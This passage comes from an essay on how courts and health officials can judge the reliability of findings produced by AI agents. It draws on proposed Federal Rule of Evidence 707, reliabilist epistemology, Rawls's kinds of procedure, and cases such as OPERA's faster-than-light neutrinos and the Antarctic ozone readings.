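| Need for an expert | None stated | Ordinarily, an expert must explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court may accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". |
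| Notice | None stated | The other side must have a fair opportunity to respond. |
| Exceptions | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |

Supporters of the proposal included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which told the committee that courts were already receiving AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Among opponents, the American Bar Association called the proposal redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" would literally cover a computer printout, and most other commentators also found the term too broad.

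The foundation also warned, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Some critics feared that it would invite lawyers to use AI without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth's reply is persuasive about the original text, and the revised draft weakens the objection further because it ordinarily requires an expert.

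Another criticism was that the rule uses terms designed for human experts. A witness told the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that it should define standards for machine opinions directly. But courts would then apply one set of standards when an expert presents the AI's output and another when no expert does.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes an alternative from Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt. Witnesses generally may not repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the definition to statements by AI. A police officer then could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the hearsay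 rules also contain a well-developed set of exceptions for deciding which statements to admit.

In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and planned to consult technology experts first. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. U.S. Courts (2026) still listed the rule under "continued consideration" in September. The committee met again in Boston on 15 October, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), but does not appear to have announced a decision on the rule. At the end of 2026, it is a draft with no legal force.

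The draft's explanatory note is still useful to an auditor. It tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators can access it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually exclude the evidence. But an expert may overcome that problem by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

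### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight but not wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how eyesight works. On this view, called process reliabilism, a low error rate can justify a belief without an explanation, which suits an official who can't follow the agent's analysis.

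Goldman treated reasoning differently from eyesight because the results of reasoning depend on the beliefs it starts from. Correct arithmetic on false figures, for example, gives a false total. He therefore required reasoning to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually leads to true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs, and he also required the starting beliefs to be justified. The agent's statistical program could meet the first condition while the insurer's diagnosis codes failed the second.

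Goldman also added a proviso that, roughly, a belief loses its justification if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them to give the belief up. Suppose the official could have had the agent tested on outcomes that neither drug affects, and the agent would have failed. The official would then not be justified in believing the report, even if no one ran the test.

Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism in 1980 with the story of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of it. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. His belief seems irrational even though a reliable process produced it. An official who signs off on an AI agent's finding without any evidence about the agent's reliability is in Norman's position, even if the agent is excellent. Whether or not reliabilism is right as a theory of belief,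 the official needs evidence of reliability, such as the agent's results on tests with known answers.

### The generality problem

A particular act of forming a belief happens only once, so we can assign it a success rate only by treating it as an instance of a type, and every act belongs to many types. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). In their example, Smith looks out of a window and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. Smith is using vision, but is also classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and these types of process may have very different success rates.

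The dementia finding has the same problem. The rates in this table are invented.

| Type of process | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|
| An AI agent analyses data. | 65% |
| This agent compares two drugs using insurance claims. | 80% |
| This agent compares two drugs' effects on a disease that doctors often fail to diagnose. | 55% |
| This agent produces this finding, from these claims, in this run. | 0% or 100% |

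The developer could quote 80% and a critic 55%, and both would be accurate. The narrowest type contains only this finding, so its rate is 100% if the finding is true and 0% if it is false. An official would already have to know whether the finding is true to use that rate.

Mark Heller replied in 1995 that context settles which type matters, because people pick out a suitable type when they ask about reliability, much as they know what "tall" means when discussing basketball players. The official's purpose does rule out some types, since someone deciding whether to endorse a claim about dementia has little use for a rate that covers every sort of data analysis. But the official and the developer may have different purposes, and then context won't settle their argument.

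James Beebe (2004) proposed a statistical rule. It starts with all the cases in which the same kind of system uses the same procedure on the same kind of problem, then keeps dividing them as long as a division changes the success rate. The rule would separate the agent's findings on strokes from those on dementia if the agent does better on one than the other, but it would keep findings from Mondays and Tuesdays together. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson (2013) showed that the rule either fails to pick out one type or divides the cases too finely. If any division is allowed, the true findings can be separated from the false ones, and every type ends up with a success rate of 0% or 100%.

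Juan Comesaña (2006) argued that rival theories also need a solution, because any theory of justification has to say which evidence a belief rests on. Comesaña proposed that the relevant type of process is forming a particular belief on the basis of particular evidence. That at least directs the official to the right question, which is how often claims like this one are true when they rest on records like these.

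The Supreme Court dealt with a practical version of the problem in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on a minivan had blown out, killing a passenger. An expert examined the tyre by eye and touch, found too few signs of misuse, and blamed a defect. Tyre experts often work this way, but the Court held that the trial judge had to ask whether the method could identify the cause of this blowout, not whether it was sound in general. The tyre was badly worn and had poorly repaired punctures.

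A narrow type is more relevant but leaves less evidence. Suppose the agent has answered 60 test questions correctly, only six of them about diseases that doctors often miss. The full 60 make an error rate above about 5% implausible, but the six alone are compatible with a rate as high as 39%. The agency can at least choose the type before it sees the test results, so that nobody can pick the most favorable one afterwards.

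### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations in which no person can know all the steps that matter. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called such processes essentially epistemically opaque. Durán and Formanek argued that scientists can still be justified in trusting the results if they have good evidence that the method is reliable. They called their view computational reliabilism and listed four sources of such evidence.

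| Indicator of reliability | What it involves | A version for the dementia study |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world | Run the agent's code on a small table with a hand-calculated answer, and compare its result for strokes with a trial. |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether the result survives changes in the model | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable definitions of dementia. |
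| History of successes and failures | Looking at how the method has done before | Find out what later trials showed about the agent's earlier findings. |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge the method and its results | Ask a dementia specialist to review the definitions and the estimate. |

Each indicator can mislead. Ten definitions of dementia may give the same answer because all ten analyses compare frail patients with healthy ones. A good track record may not generalize, since the earlier findings may have concerned easier diseases. Specialists may accept a result because they expected it. Durán and Formanek do not provide a formula for combining the indicators, so two officials could look at the same evidence and reach different decisions.

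Eamon Duede (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*. Scientists usually trust an instrument because someone understands how it works, and an expert because other experts can assess that person's judgement. Duede argued that neither reason applies to deep learning, the technology behind today's language models. In Duede's view, deep-learning models may well be reliable, but scientists need a new account of what justifies believing that they are. The objection only partly applies to an AI agent that writes ordinary statistical code, because a statistician can read the code that applied the agent's definition of dementia, even though nobody can fully explain why the agent chose that definition.

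In a 2025 chapter, Durán regrouped the indicators under technical performance, scientific practice, and the social process by which communities come to regard an algorithm as reliable. The last group needs care because a community can be wrong for a long time. American courts accepted bite-mark comparison for decades before scientific reviews found no good evidence that examiners could reliably identify a biter.

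### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

Even a reliable process sometimes gives a wrong answer. John Rawls drew a distinction about fairness in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that also applies to research, and it helps explain what such errors mean for someone who relies on a procedure.

A perfect procedure has an independent standard for the right result and a sure way of reaching it. If a cake should be shared equally, the person who cuts it can be given the last piece, and will then cut equal slices to avoid being left with a small one. An imperfect procedure has an independent standard but no sure way of meeting it. A criminal trial should convict people who committed the crime and nobody else, yet a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. A pure procedure has no independent standard. If gamblers freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of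 money is fair because the bets were fair, whoever wins.

Checking a formal proof in Lean is close to a perfect procedure, because a correct checker rejects every proof that does not follow from the axioms. The dementia study is an imperfect procedure, because no protocol can guarantee that the agent will find out whether the drug lowers the risk.

A randomised trial is an imperfect procedure that contains a pure one. If a computer assigns patients to the two drugs by a fair draw, the draw can't produce a wrong assignment, because no patient has a correct group. The trial as a whole can still reach a false conclusion, for instance because the draw happened to put more patients with early memory loss in one group.

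Officials make a mistake if they treat an imperfect procedure as a pure one by regarding a finding as correct because the agent followed the rules. Courts do something somewhat similar for a practical reason, which is that people need trials to end. A defendant acquitted in an American court usually can't be tried again for the same crime, even if new evidence appears. A health agency has no such reason and can withdraw its endorsement when a clinical trial contradicts the agent's finding.

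### When a surprising result suggests a fault

A finding can be right or wrong regardless of the procedure that produced it, so a result that conflicts with other knowledge can be evidence against the method. In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They had spent months searching for errors and asked other physicists to help. Most physicists thought an unknown fault was far more likely than a breach of special relativity. The following year, the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate, and corrected measurements showed no such effect.

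How strongly a reported benefit suggests a faulty study depends on how often the ideas being tested are true. Suppose 10% of an agent's studies contain a serious fault, and a faulty study reports a benefit half the time, whether or not there is one. A sound study reports a benefit 80% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't. If half the ideas the agent tests are true, about 12% of the studies that report a benefit are faulty, slightly more than the 10% among all its studies. If only one idea in 100 is true, 49% of the studies that report a benefit are faulty.

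In that second case, an auditor who ruled out every fault would raise the probability that the surprising finding is true from about 8% to only 14%, because most of the positive results that remained would be due to chance.

A surprising result is evidence against the method only if a faulty method is more likely than a sound one to produce it. Suppose the typical fault blurs the data, so that a faulty study reports a benefit only 5% of the time. Then about 9% of the surprising positive results would come from faulty studies, slightly below the 10% share of faulty studies overall. OPERA's result pointed to a fault because a timing error can easily make particles seem to arrive early.

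The official could therefore look for surprises that a known fault would explain, though this requires examining the result itself. Dementia develops over years, so a blood-pressure drug is unlikely to prevent many cases within a month. If the agent's figures show a large gap between the two drugs in the first month, the two groups of patients probably differed before treatment. A gap that appears only after several years fits a real effect better, though the groups may still have differed.

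Sometimes a whole field uses a faulty method. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, using methods that were normal in psychology. Eight of the experiments appeared to show that people can sense future events. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues concluded that psychologists needed to change how they analysed data, and in 2012 three attempts to replicate one of the experiments failed. An auditor who compared Bem's work with the standards of the time might have found little to criticise.

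But a rule that rejected every surprising result would also reject real discoveries. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low satellite readings of ozone over Antarctica as possible errors. The agency's scientists were still checking them in 1985 when British researchers using ground-based instruments announced the ozone hole. It was reasonable to flag the readings, but deleting them would have been a serious mistake.

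People also tend to look for faults mainly in results they dislike. Michael Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers rated the method more highly when the results supported their own views. An official who hopes that the drug works may do the same. The agency could have an auditor write down a judgement of the method before seeing the result, then record any change to that judgement afterwards and the reason for it. It could also list in advance the checks that a surprising result will trigger, and carry them out whether or not the surprise is welcome.
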